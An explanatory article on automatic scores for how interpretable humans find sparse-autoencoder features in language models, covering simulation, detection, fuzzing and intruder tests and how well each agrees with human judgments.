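# Automatic measures of how interpretable humans find a model's features

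## What the question asks and where it comes from

An automatic interpretability measure gives part of a neural network a numerical score that should track how well a person could understand what that part does. These measures belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks produce their outputs, and researchers mostly apply them to language models.

The parts at issue here are features. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers represents every token (a word or a fragment of one) as a long list of numbers, the activations. The obvious unit to study is a single position in that list, a neuron, but neurons tend to respond to unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A feature is a direction in the space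 of activations, which usually amounts to a weighted mix of many neurons. Researchers look for features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite the activations x as a sum:

x ≈ b + f_1(x)·d_1 + f_2(x)·d_2 + … + f_M(x)·d_M

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, f_i(x) is its strength on the current token (never negative), and b is a constant. M is much larger than the number of neurons, but training pushes almost all strengths to zero on any one token. Training doesn't specify which features the SAE should find, so the features have no names.

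To work out what a feature means, researchers read its activating contexts, the short stretches of text on which its strength is above zero. For example, one feature in Google DeepMind's announcement of *Gemma Scope* (2024) fires on "socks" in a mention of knocking people's socks off, "nail" in hitting the nail on the head, "Croesus" in a comparison with his riches, and "hot" in a mention of hot cakes. The words have nothing in common except that each is part of an idiom. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, lists a similar one among the 16,384 features of a single SAE. It is active on 0.312% of tokens and makes the model more likely to produce words like "phrase", "proverb" and "adage". A language model wrote the site's description of the feature, "expressions and idioms, especially popular sayings".

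Even in easy cases such as idioms, a person's judgment of a feature depends on which contexts they see. Bricken and colleagues found that when a feature for Arabic script was strongly active, 98% of the tokens were in Arabic script, compared with only 25% when it was barely active. A rater who saw only the strongest examples would conclude that the feature responds only to Arabic script.

Rating features carefully by hand is slow. Bricken and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had no metric they trusted more than human judgment, so one of them scored samples from the whole range of activation strengths, blinded to what he was scoring. He gave points for his confidence in an interpretation, its specificity, and how well it fitted both the activating tokens and the feature's effect on the model's output. He scored 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons, and they called the approach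 "labor intensive". A year later, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million features, though many probably overlap. At one minute per feature, rating them all would take one person 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work.

The same report ends with a list of open problems by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Item 3 under the heading "Red-teaming SAEs", which collects possible weaknesses of the method, is whether researchers can find "computable, quantitative measures" that are "a useful proxy for how 'interpretable' humans think ...". The items just above it are about whether SAEs find the "true" concepts in a model and how robust claims about the interpretability of their features are. The question belongs with them because part of the case for SAEs is that their features look meaningful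 to people, and nobody can check that impression across millions of features without a way to measure it.

In the question, Nanda cites *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI. In their method, one language model writes an explanation of a neuron, another predicts the neuron's activations from the explanation, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. So a candidate measure already existed when Nanda wrote the list, but it was still unclear whether the score tracks how interpretable people find a neuron.

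### The two studies in the Gemma Scope report

Lieberum and colleagues reproduce two studies that bear on this, one with human raters and one with a simulation score. Both come from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the JumpReLU SAE and checked whether its features were as interpretable as those of two rival designs, the TopK SAE and the Gated SAE. The three designs differ in how they set features to zero. A TopK SAE keeps the K strongest features on each token. A JumpReLU SAE zeroes any feature that falls below a threshold learned for that feature. A Gated SAE determines whether a feature is on separately from estimating its strength. All the SAEs had about 131,000 features and were attached to Gemma 2 9B at layers 9, 20 and 31. Within each layer, they were attached to the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, which is the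 running total that passes from layer to layer.

For the human study, the team picked 81 SAEs, three of different sparsity for each combination of design, layer and site. Each of five raters judged one feature from every SAE, in random order, giving 405 ratings. Raters saw summary information and activating examples from the full range of activation strengths. They answered yes, maybe or no to whether the feature was mostly monosemantic (had one meaning), and wrote a short explanation where possible. The three designs received similar distributions of answers.

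That result is fairly coarse. Each design got 135 ratings, so a share near one half has a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and a 10-point gap between two designs could easily be missed. Human ratings are hard to make more precise, as an earlier study by much the same team shows. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of 342 features and paired them by rater, model, layer and site to reduce noise. With no counted as 0, maybe as 1 and yes as 2, Gated SAEs scored 0.13 points higher than the older design, but the 90% confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.26, so the researchers could not tell whether the advantage was real.

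The automated study in *Jumping Ahead* was far larger, covering 1,000 features from each of 154 SAEs. Gemini Flash, a small and fast Google model, received a list of texts on which a feature was active, with the activations rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and wrote an explanation of the feature. It then used the explanation to predict the feature's activation on every token, and the team computed the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true values. The average correlation was slightly higher for JumpReLU SAEs than for Gated ones, but scores varied widely within each design. Lieberum and colleagues say both studies show "little discernible difference" between the three designs.

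As a baseline, the team also scored a JumpReLU SAE with random weights on the residual stream at layer 20. Its features are arbitrary directions with low values set to zero. They scored markedly worse than trained features, which is some evidence that the measure works, but their average was still clearly above zero. One possible reason is that even an arbitrary direction responds more to some tokens than to others, and a language model can detect part of that pattern. Another is that Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same texts it had used to write the explanation. It did not see the true values the second time, but an explanation that only described quirks of those texts could still have scored well. Bricken and colleagues avoided this by testing on text that the explainer had not seen. The human study had no random baseline, so it is unclear whether people would also have found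 some sense in the random features.

The two studies both found that the designs do not differ much. Their agreement gives very little support for the simulation score, because random scores would also have shown little difference between the designs.

Nanda's question is about individual features, so even a close match between averages would not answer it. Suppose each design has ten features. People judge six of them interpretable, and six get a good automatic score. Both measures then give 60% for every design, but the two sets of six may share only two features, and the measures would then conflict on the other eight. Answering the question would take human and automatic scores for the same features, and *Jumping Ahead* contains no such comparison. Its appendix only breaks the simulation scores down by layer and site, and they are lowest for layer 20 and the attention outputs.

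Google DeepMind (2025) announced a successor, Gemma Scope 2, on December 19, 2025, without having answered the question about a proxy. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the release's features with an automated score "rather than human raters". Its new list of open problems leaves that question out, but this doesn't mean anyone has settled it.

McDougall and colleagues still see "no consensus" on what makes a metric for SAEs reliable, and they wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that they had deprioritized fundamental research on SAEs.

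### What counts as human judgment

Any test of a proxy needs human judgments to compare it with, and researchers have collected at least three different things under that name.

The simplest method is to have a person read some activating contexts and give an opinion on whether the feature makes sense, as the raters in *Jumping Ahead* did. Opinions are quick to give, but they shift with the instructions. Raters in the Gated SAE study decided whether the feature had an explanation, in particular for its strongest examples, while those in *Jumping Ahead* saw examples of every strength and decided whether the feature was mostly monosemantic. Bricken and colleagues warn that many neurons with several meanings seem to have only one if you look just at the top examples, so the same neuron could get a yes under the Gated SAE instructions and a no under those in *Jumping Ahead*.

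People can also rate how well an explanation, usually a sentence written by a language model, fits a set of contexts. Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues used ratings of this sort in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). A low rating is ambiguous, because the feature may have no clear meaning or the explainer may have described it badly. If a model described the idiom feature as "words for food and clothing", the explanation would deserve a low rating even though the feature is clear. The subtitle of *FADE* (2025), "Why Bad Descriptions Happen to Good Features", refers to this mismatch. According to *Beyond Top Activations*, crowdworker ratings are also noisy and costly, and they typically cover only the inputs that activate a feature most.

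Finally, interpretability can be measured by success at a task that requires understanding the feature. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, call a feature interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and so tell activating from non-activating examples. They test this with intruder detection, in which the person must find the one non-activating example among five. The person doesn't have to put the meaning into words, so a feature that is easy to recognize but hard to describe can still do well. Feeling sure of a wrong interpretation doesn't help. But success only shows that the person found some difference between the examples. A feature that fires on a broad, loosely defined topic might pass, even though a careful rater would hesitate to say it has one meaning.

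Nanda's wording, how interpretable humans "think" a feature is, suggests measuring people's opinions. Task success seems a better target for most practical purposes, because a researcher who relies on a feature needs to be right about when it fires. Either choice is defensible, but evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other. A score that agrees with ratings of explanations might track the quality of the explainer, and might be a poor guide to which features people understand.

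### Validity and reliability

Measurement theory distinguishes validity from reliability, which helps sort the evidence. A score is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, which here is human judgment. It is reliable if it stays the same when arbitrary choices in the procedure change, such as which activating contexts the explainer sees. A score can be reliable without being valid. For example, counting how often a feature fires over a fixed set of texts gives the same result every time, but it doesn't measure how understandable the feature is.

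The usual statistic for validity in this literature is the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings. Rank n features by human judgment and again by the automatic score, and let D be the sum of the squared differences between each feature's two ranks. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1))

The result is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and around 0 for unrelated ones. For example, if people rank five features 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the score ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, four features are off by one place, so D = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Yes/maybe/no answers give the human ranking only three levels, which produces many ties, and these require an adjusted calculation.

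Low reliability also limits how much validity a study can observe. In classical test theory, the correlation between two noisy measures cannot be expected to exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Human judgments are noisy too. When Paulo and Belrose did the intruder task themselves on 40 features, with three to five trials per feature, their scores correlated at 0.87. If we take that as the reliability of one labeler, an automatic score with a reliability of 0.5 could be expected to correlate with that labeler at no more than about √(0.87 × 0.5) ≈ 0.66, even if it measured exactly the right thing. The studies of opinions offer no comparable figure. The Gated SAE study gave each rater different features, *Jumping Ahead* closely followed its design, and neither reports how often two people agreed about the same feature.

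Paulo and Belrose treat human evaluation as the gold standard and hold that language-model evaluators are valid only to the extent that their judgments correlate strongly with people's. By that standard, a good proxy would rank individual features much as people do, ideally agreeing with them about as closely as two people agree with each other. It would have to do so for weak activations as well as strong ones, and on features of every quality, because telling the idiom feature from a random direction is much easier than ranking two trained features that both look plausible. It should give nearly the same answer when rerun with different example texts. It also has to use little enough compute to run on tens of millions of features, because people wanted a proxy in order to work at that scale.

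## How the automatic scores are computed

Most automatic scores test a written explanation of a feature. One language model, the explainer, describes the feature, and another, the scorer, uses the description to predict where the feature fires in other texts. The scores differ in the exact prediction task and in the texts used, and the choice of texts can affect the score as much as the task does.

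### Simulation

Bills and colleagues developed the original procedure in 2023, for neurons rather than SAE features. GPT-4 was both explainer and scorer for neurons from GPT-2 XL, a far smaller model. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes the settings. The explainer saw the five 64-token excerpts that activated the neuron most strongly, with negative activations set to zero and the others rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10. The scorer then used only the explanation to predict a number from 0 to 10 for every token of the test excerpts.

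The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the true activations. If a_t is the true activation on token t, s_t is the predicted one, and ā and s̄ are their averages,

r = Σ(s_t − s̄)(a_t − ā) / √(Σ(s_t − s̄)² · Σ(a_t − ā)²)

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and 0 means there is no linear relation. The score depends only on the pattern, so predictions that are all double the actual activations still score 1.

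Neurons fire rarely, so a few random excerpts may contain hardly any activations to predict, and if they contain none, the correlation is undefined. Bills and colleagues therefore computed one score on five random excerpts and another, called top-and-random, on a mix of five random excerpts and five on which the neuron is most active. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), gives another reason for the mixture. Many neurons have several meanings, so no simple explanation could cover everything they do, but the mixed sample still gives some idea of how the method would perform on units with a single meaning. However, the mixture biases the score toward strong activations.

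OpenAI published explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The vast majority scored poorly, and just over 1,000, about 0.3%, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. The low scores were probably due in part to the neurons themselves. The team also searched for directions that were easy to explain, repeatedly adjusting each direction to raise its own score. According to Atkinson and Feucht, these directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718 in layer 10, compared with 0.147 for that layer's neurons.

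A correlation shows how well an explanation predicts a neuron's activations, but it doesn't show whether the mistakes matter to the model. Bills and colleagues measured that with a more expensive ablation score, in which they overwrote the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and checked how much the model's output changed:

ablation score = 1 − E_x[AvgJSD(m(x, n = s(x)) ‖ m(x))] / E_x[AvgJSD(m(x, n = μ) ‖ m(x))]

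Here m(x) denotes the model's normal next-token probabilities at each position in text x. In m(x, n = s(x)), neuron n takes the predicted activations s(x), and in m(x, n = μ) it always takes its average value μ. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. AvgJSD averages it over the positions in a text, and E_x averages over texts. The score is 1 if the predictions leave the output unchanged, 0 if they do only as well as the constant average, and negative if they do worse.

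*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) notes that most explanations in Bills and colleagues' study scored very close to 0 on this measure when the test text was random. It also compared the two scores on a vision model and found a clear quadratic relationship, which would explain how a mediocre correlation can accompany an ablation score near zero.

Bills and colleagues treated ablation as the gold standard and used correlation as a substitute that takes less compute. They therefore originally judged scores by the model's behavior, which is separate from human understanding. Atkinson and Feucht mention the worry that an explanation might help GPT-4 predict a neuron's activity in a way that no person could follow.

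### An explanation that is too broad

Simulation can give a high score to an explanation that is too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron, found by Leo Gao of the OpenAI team, that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An explanation that covers every use of "stop" still gets a high score. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives a similar example in which a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't".

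Suppose the explainer describes that feature as "the word stop". The explanation has perfect recall, since it covers every token on which the feature fires. Its precision is low, because the feature is silent on many of the tokens it picks out. Whether the simulation score reflects this depends on the sample. Take ten tokens, on two of which the feature fires, and a scorer that predicts 10 for every "stop" and 0 for everything else:

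| Tokens | True activation | Prediction if the sample has other uses of "stop" | Prediction if it has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| "stop" after "won't" | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Two further tokens | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Six further tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the same feature and explanation, r = 84/√(80.4 × 240) ≈ 0.60 when the sample contains two other uses of "stop", and r = 112/√(80.4 × 160) ≈ 0.99 when it contains none.

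Real samples are much closer to the second case. If other uses of "stop" made up one token in 5,000, a sample of five random 64-token excerpts would contain one only about 6% of the time. Testing precision properly would take far more random text, which Gao and colleagues call extremely expensive when GPT-4 has to simulate every token. They also expect the problem to get worse in larger SAEs, whose features are rarer and more specific.

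### Explanations as classifiers

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI argue that an explanation should work as a binary classifier, separating the contexts that activate a feature from those that don't. An SAE feature is zero almost everywhere, so most of the variation in its activations is between on and off. A predictor that gives the feature's average strength when it is on, and zero otherwise, would therefore capture most of the variation in its activations. In the "stop" example, the predictions that scored 0.99 did not distinguish between 8 and 6.

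They also object that simulation focuses only on activating examples. This is a little unfair, since they describe the mix of top-activating and random excerpts as standard, but the calculation above shows why a few random excerpts don't help much.

Detection is the most direct test of a classifier. The scorer receives the explanation with five short contexts at a time, and marks each context 1 if it predicts that the feature fires anywhere in it and 0 if not. The main experiments used 100 activating contexts per feature, ten from each tenth of its range of activation strengths, and 100 random non-activating ones, all about 32 tokens long. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

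The choice of negatives affects detection just as it affects simulation. Suppose the scorer gets four activating and four non-activating contexts, along with the explanation "the word stop". If none of the negatives contains "stop", it gets all eight right. If two of them do, it wrongly accepts both and its accuracy drops to 75%. If "stop" appears once per 5,000 tokens, 100 random contexts would contain fewer than one on average, so the score would stay above 99%. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random negatives cannot show whether a feature fires on a word in general or only in a certain setting. One remedy is to take negatives from the activating contexts of similar features, meaning those whose directions in the SAE point nearly the same way. EleutherAI tried this in 2024, but had not yet accounted for the fact that similar features often fire together.

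Fuzzing tests an explanation on individual tokens. The scorer sees contexts in which the feature fires, with some tokens marked, and decides whether all the marked tokens fit the explanation. EleutherAI's first version used 70 contexts per feature. It marked the tokens on which the feature fired in 50 of them, and randomly chosen tokens on which it didn't fire in the other 20. Fuzzing is even worse than detection at exposing the flaw in the "stop" explanation, because the correct marks are always on "stop" and the wrong ones are nearly always on some other word, so the scorer can get everything right without knowing that "don't" matters.

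Fuzzing and detection can give very different scores for the same feature. A feature in Gemma 2 9B that the explainer described as verbs linking a subject to additional information scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer recognized the right verbs when they were marked, but such verbs appear in so many sentences that it could not tell which contexts would activate the feature. Simulation is also harder than fuzzing, because the scorer has to locate the active tokens itself. A feature described as web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could tell a marked address from other marked text, but it could not tell which parts of the address were active.

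Two other scores use a number for each context instead of a yes-or-no answer. Each score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen activating context gets a higher number than a randomly chosen non-activating one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level.

- **Surprisal.** The number is log p(x|z) − log p(x|z̃), where p(x|z) is the probability that a language model gives to context x after reading explanation z, and z̃ is the filler description "Various unrelated sentences". A good explanation should make activating contexts easier to predict.
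- **Embedding.** A small model with 400 million parameters turns the explanation and each context into vectors, and the number is the cosine similarity between them. This treats the explanation as a search query.

Paulo and colleagues computed all of these scores for the same 800 explanations. Fuzzing had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with simulation, compared with 0.44 for detection, 0.28 for embedding and 0.15 for surprisal. They think this is because fuzzing and simulation depend mostly on which tokens are active, while the other scores depend more on which contexts are active. A result for one score may therefore not hold for another.

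They also estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features with 100 contexts each. The scorer was Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, except for the embedding score:

| Score | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 4,000 | none | $50 |
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 |
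| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 |

The cheaper form of simulation gets all the predictions from a single pass through the text. It requires the probabilities that the scorer assigns to tokens in its own prompt. Providers of the leading closed models didn't offer these, so anyone using those models had to pay for the token-by-token form. At these prices, scoring the 30 million features in Gemma Scope would cost about $15,000 with embedding, $176,000 with detection, and between $1.1 million and $5.6 million with simulation.

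### Scoring what a feature does

All of these scores concern the inputs that make a feature fire, but some features are easier to understand from their effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, although the texts that activate it follow no simple pattern.

Their intervention score is for such cases. The model continues a prompt twice, once normally and once with the feature turned up, and the scorer measures how much more probable the explanation looks after the altered text:

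S = E_x[ E_i[log p(z|i)] − E_g[log p(z|g)] ]

Here x is a prompt, i is a continuation with the feature turned up, g is a normal continuation, and z is an explanation of the feature's effect. Turning up any direction far enough can make it look meaningful, because it forces the model to repeat the same few words. The researchers therefore compare features only at equal strength, defined as the average change in the model's next-token probabilities (the KL divergence). Features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this output-based test than those with high ones, so a low score on an input-based test doesn't prove that people can't understand the feature.

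### Ratings and rankings

A scorer can also rate how well an explanation fits a text. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3 Opus do this for features from another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Opus gave a 3 if the explanation cleanly identified the activating text, a 2 if it was loosely related to that text or fitted the words near it, a 1 if it was only vaguely related or fitted a more distant part of the context, and a 0 if it was irrelevant. The researchers collected ratings for about 1,000 activations of each of four features, and later compared random features with neurons.

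Claude saw only texts on which the feature fired, so "the word stop" would get a 3 every time. Templeton and colleagues write that they had more difficulty measuring sensitivity, meaning how reliably a feature fires on text that matches its explanation, partly because such text is hard to generate without bias.

The purity measure in *FADE* also starts from ratings, but it includes texts on which the feature is weak or silent. A language model rates whether each text clearly expresses the concept in the explanation, partly expresses it, or doesn't express it at all, and the researchers discard the middle group. They then go down the remaining texts from the strongest activation to the weakest and compute the average precision:

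AP = Σ_j (r_j − r_{j−1}) · p_j

At each activation threshold j, p_j is the share of texts at or above the threshold that express the concept, and r_j is the share of all concept texts that are at or above it. Purity is low when a feature fires strongly on unrelated texts, but it is much less sensitive to explanations that are too broad. In the case with four activating contexts and four others, two of which contain "stop", purity would be (4/6) × 1 + (2/6) × (6/8) ≈ 0.92, even though the feature does not fire on a third of the texts that fit its explanation.

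The paper gives a real example of this kind, a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" with the description "belt". Its purity was high, but a companion measure, clarity, revealed the problem. When a language model wrote new texts from the description, they did not reliably activate the feature.

An explanation can also score high by listing several meanings. If a feature fires on both Socrates and Los Angeles, an explanation that names both can predict it perfectly, but a person asked whether the feature has one meaning should say no. Zhang and Wang conclude that such scores measure whether a feature's meanings can be put into words, not how many it has. Their alternative, DAME, limits the length of explanations and has the scorer rank three texts, one each from the feature's low, medium and high activations. A random ordering would be entirely correct one time in six. Researchers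 disagree about whether lists are a fault. Paulo and colleagues tell their explainer not to write them, while *FADE* accepts a feature with several unrelated meanings as long as the description covers them all.

### Scores without an explanation

Paulo and Belrose would drop the explanation because writing one adds choices, such as the prompt and the explainer's settings, that are likely to affect the result. They also question whether an interpretable feature must have a meaning that fits into a short phrase. OpenAI similarly noted in 2023 that some neurons might represent concepts that people have no words for.

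This is a good argument if the aim is to find out whether people can understand a feature. It is weaker for labeling features so that researchers can search for them, which depends on the quality of the explanation.

Their main test, intruder detection, adapts an older one for topic models, which are statistical models that sort the words in a collection of texts into themes, called topics. Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009) used the older test in *Reading Tea Leaves* to find out whether the topics made sense to people. As Mayhew (2013) describes it in slides about the paper, the experimenter takes the five most probable words in a topic, adds an intruder that is improbable in that topic but probable in another, shuffles all six, and asks a person to pick the odd one out. The intruder should be obvious if the topic is coherent.

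In the version for features, a person or a language model tries to pick out the intruder from five contexts, four of which activate the feature, so guessing is right 20% of the time. The four activating contexts come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, so weak and strong activations can be scored separately. The intruder activates other features but not this one. Markers show the active tokens in the four activating contexts, and the same number of randomly chosen tokens are marked in the intruder so that the presence of markers doesn't identify it. The feature's score is the share of correct answers, averaged over the tenths. With 100 trials and a true accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points.

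Paulo and Belrose found that only a powerful language model gives meaningful scores on this task, so they also tried a cheaper method, example embedding. A model with just 22 million parameters turns contexts into vectors. For an activating context q, the method computes

Δ = (average cosine similarity of q to other activating contexts) − (average cosine similarity of q to non-activating contexts)

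and does the reverse for a non-activating one. It then summarizes the results as an AUROC. The method is very fast, but most of the scores were close to the chance level of 0.5, and even for the strongest tenth of activations they were only between 0.64 and 0.70. The vectors reflect the whole context and hardly register which token is active. Sentences that contain "don't stop" can be about music, traffic or medication, so they may have little else in common.

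Removing the explanation doesn't remove the dependence on negatives. Someone who looks at four contexts with "stop" marked in each, and misses the role of "don't", will still spot an intruder that has other words marked. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describe two tests with harder comparisons, both of which also use examples in place of an explanation:

- **Contrastive evaluation.** Claude writes pairs of sentences that are as similar as possible, except that only one involves a given concept, such as sarcasm or the taste of coffee. For a feature that fires on one sentence of a pair, the judge sees some of its activating examples and guesses which sentence it was.
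- **Sort evaluation.** The judge sees examples for two features and decides which of them a new text is more likely to activate. This is hardest when the features are closely related.

Random guessing is right half the time in both tests. The contrastive test was motivated by a common problem where a feature that seemed to represent flowers would fire on a description of one flower but not another. A pair like "don't stop the car" and "please stop the car" would help show whether a feature responds to the word "stop" or to a request to stop. But the pairs come from a fixed list of concepts, so many features will never be tested on a pair that would reveal this kind of mistake.

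Anthropic chose among versions of these tests by looking for scores that improved as the SAE's loss fell, not by comparing the scores with human ratings. Earlier experiments had convinced its researchers that a lower loss meant better features.

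## Comparisons of automatic scores with human judgments

Bills and colleagues checked their simulation score against human judgments from the start, hiring contractors to write and evaluate explanations of neurons. According to Atkinson and Feucht, people preferred the explanations that scored well, which is some evidence that those explanations make sense to people and not just to GPT-4. But this preference only shows that the score can pick out better explanations, not that people understand the highest-scoring neurons best.

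A few months later, Bricken and colleagues compared features with neurons, using both human and automatic scores. Their blinded annotator gave the median feature interval 12 points, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median neuron got 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about it. Claude then explained each feature or neuron and predicted its activations on 540 tokens. Its predictions were also much better for features. In another test, Claude used the explanations to guess which next tokens a feature or neuron promotes. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where chance was 50%.

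The automatic scores and human judgments agreed about which group was easier to understand. However, the groups were so far apart that even a crude score would have separated them.

### Ratings of explanations

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* reports a more demanding comparison, made one explanation at a time. People read an explanation next to a text and rated it 1 if the two were unrelated, 2 if vaguely related, 3 if the explanation was incomplete but present in the text, and 4 if it described the activation of the tokens. Each explanation's rating was its average over at least five texts. The study covered 700 texts and 81 explanations.

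| Score | Spearman correlation with human ratings | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.55 to 0.79 |
| Simulation | 0.60 | 0.43 to 0.73 |
| Detection | 0.59 | 0.42 to 0.72 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | 0.12 to 0.52 |
| Embedding | 0.32 | 0.10 to 0.51 |

The paper gives the correlations but not the intervals, which come from a standard approximation. This approximation converts a correlation ρ into z = artanh(ρ), which has a standard error of about √(1.06/(n − 3)), or 0.117 for n = 81. For fuzzing, z is 0.848 ± 0.229, which converts back to an interval for ρ of 0.55 to 0.79.

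The large overlap between the intervals for fuzzing and detection doesn't settle which is better, because both correlations use the same explanations and ratings. Much of their error is therefore shared and cancels out when we subtract one from the other. A paired test accounts for this, but it requires the correlation between the two scores, which was 0.73 on a different set of 800 explanations. If it was about the same here, the paired test gives p ≈ 0.1, which is at best weak evidence of a difference. Fuzzing's lead over surprisal and embedding is much too large to be due to chance.

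A correlation of 0.69 is decent, but Paulo and colleagues don't report how well the raters agreed with each other, so it is hard to say how close this is to the best possible result. The rating scale may also favor fuzzing, because the top mark is for describing which tokens are active, which is what fuzzing tests.

People and automatic scores may also make the same mistakes. Paulo and colleagues modeled their scale on Anthropic's, which covers only texts that activate the feature. If their raters also saw only such texts, they would have missed the flaw in the explanation "the word stop", as fuzzing usually does. The human ratings would then agree with the fuzzing score even though both were wrong about the feature.

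### People and models on the intruder task

Paulo and Belrose gave people and language models the same intruder task, which doesn't use explanations. They did the human part themselves, on 56 features from SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They saw 10 to 20 sets of examples for most features and picked the intruder 65% of the time, or 78% for the strongest activations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet saw 50 sets per feature. The Spearman correlation between human and model accuracy was 0.85, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.75 to 0.91.

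Claude was usually less accurate than the human. Paulo and Belrose find this reassuring because it suggests Claude was not relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see. The gap also means Claude's accuracy is better for ranking features than for estimating how many of them people can understand.

How well automatic scores match human accuracy depends on the model. On the same features, the Pearson correlation with human accuracy was 0.84 for Claude, 0.83 for Gemini Flash 2.0, and 0.77 for Llama 3.1 70B. It fell to 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B, which found the intruder only 27% of the time. The larger models correlated with one another at 0.85 to 0.91, more closely than any of them did with the human. Their scores may reflect something they have in common that people lack, but the human scores could also just be noisier. With 15 sets of examples and a true accuracy of 65%, the standard error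 is about 12 percentage points.

Two people's scores on 40 features had a correlation of 0.87, which is the natural benchmark for an automatic score. This looks too high, because with only three to five sets per feature, luck would typically move a feature's measured accuracy by more than 20 points. If the two people had judged different examples, their scores would probably have correlated much less. They may have seen the same ones, in which case an unusually easy or hard set would have moved both scores together. Claude's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's, so it is uncertain whether Claude agrees with people as well as they agree with each other.

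The raters were also SAE researchers who had designed the test. Other people might find the task harder, or struggle with different features.

Claude had an advantage over the explanation-based scores in this comparison because it did exactly the same task as the humans, which involves no explanation. Human intruder accuracy had a Pearson correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.50 with detection, and 0.48 with example embedding. A paired test on the 56 features gives p ≈ 0.02 for the difference between fuzzing and detection, which is reasonable evidence that fuzzing is the better proxy of the two. Part of fuzzing's lead may come from its format, since fuzzing and the intruder task both mark tokens in the text and detection doesn't.

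Vision researchers had already used a similar method. Paulo and Belrose cite work by Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues in which people saw two images and had to pick the one that strongly activated part of a vision model. In 2024, Zimmermann and two colleagues published a paper on measuring interpretability at scale without humans.

### Two checks from 2026

Two more recent papers propose new methods and each include a small human study to justify their automatic scores. Both report high agreement between the scores and human judgments, but the results are hard to generalize, for different reasons.

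*C2R* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) used a score much like detection. Three annotators each studied activating texts for 30 features from Gemma 2 2B, wrote their own explanations, and predicted whether each feature would fire on 15 new texts. GPT-5-mini made the same predictions from model-written explanations. Its answers matched the annotators' 97.3% of the time, but its feature scores had an average correlation of only 0.74 with theirs, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 across annotators.

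Both figures can be right, because a correlation depends on how much the features differ from one another. Suppose the human and automatic scores have the same mean and the same variance s², and let v be the average squared difference between them. Then

r = 1 − v/(2s²)

A 97.3% match means that about 12 of an annotator's 450 answers differed from the model's. If those 12 fell on 12 different features, each would shift one feature's score by one answer, and the mean squared difference between the annotator's and the model's scores would be 12/30 = 0.4. A correlation of 0.74 would then imply that the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.9 answers out of 15, so most features had nearly the same score. With a standard deviation of 2.5 answers, the same 12 disagreements would have given a correlation of about 0.97. The scores probably were this close together, since the averages for the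 five SAE designs in the paper were all between 0.88 and 0.92.

The more relevant figure for a proxy that has to rank features is 0.74. A high match rate is also easy to get when many of the texts are obviously unrelated to the feature. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to decide whether a feature for round shapes fires on a list of Asian countries.

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that explains how the texts that activate a feature relate to its effect on the model's output. For example, a feature might fire on "cat" and promote words like "cute". A language model rates each explanation from 1 to 5. Two researchers with experience of SAEs rated 40 of the explanations without seeing the automatic scores or each other's ratings. Their ratings had Spearman correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the automatic scores, and 0.87 with each other.

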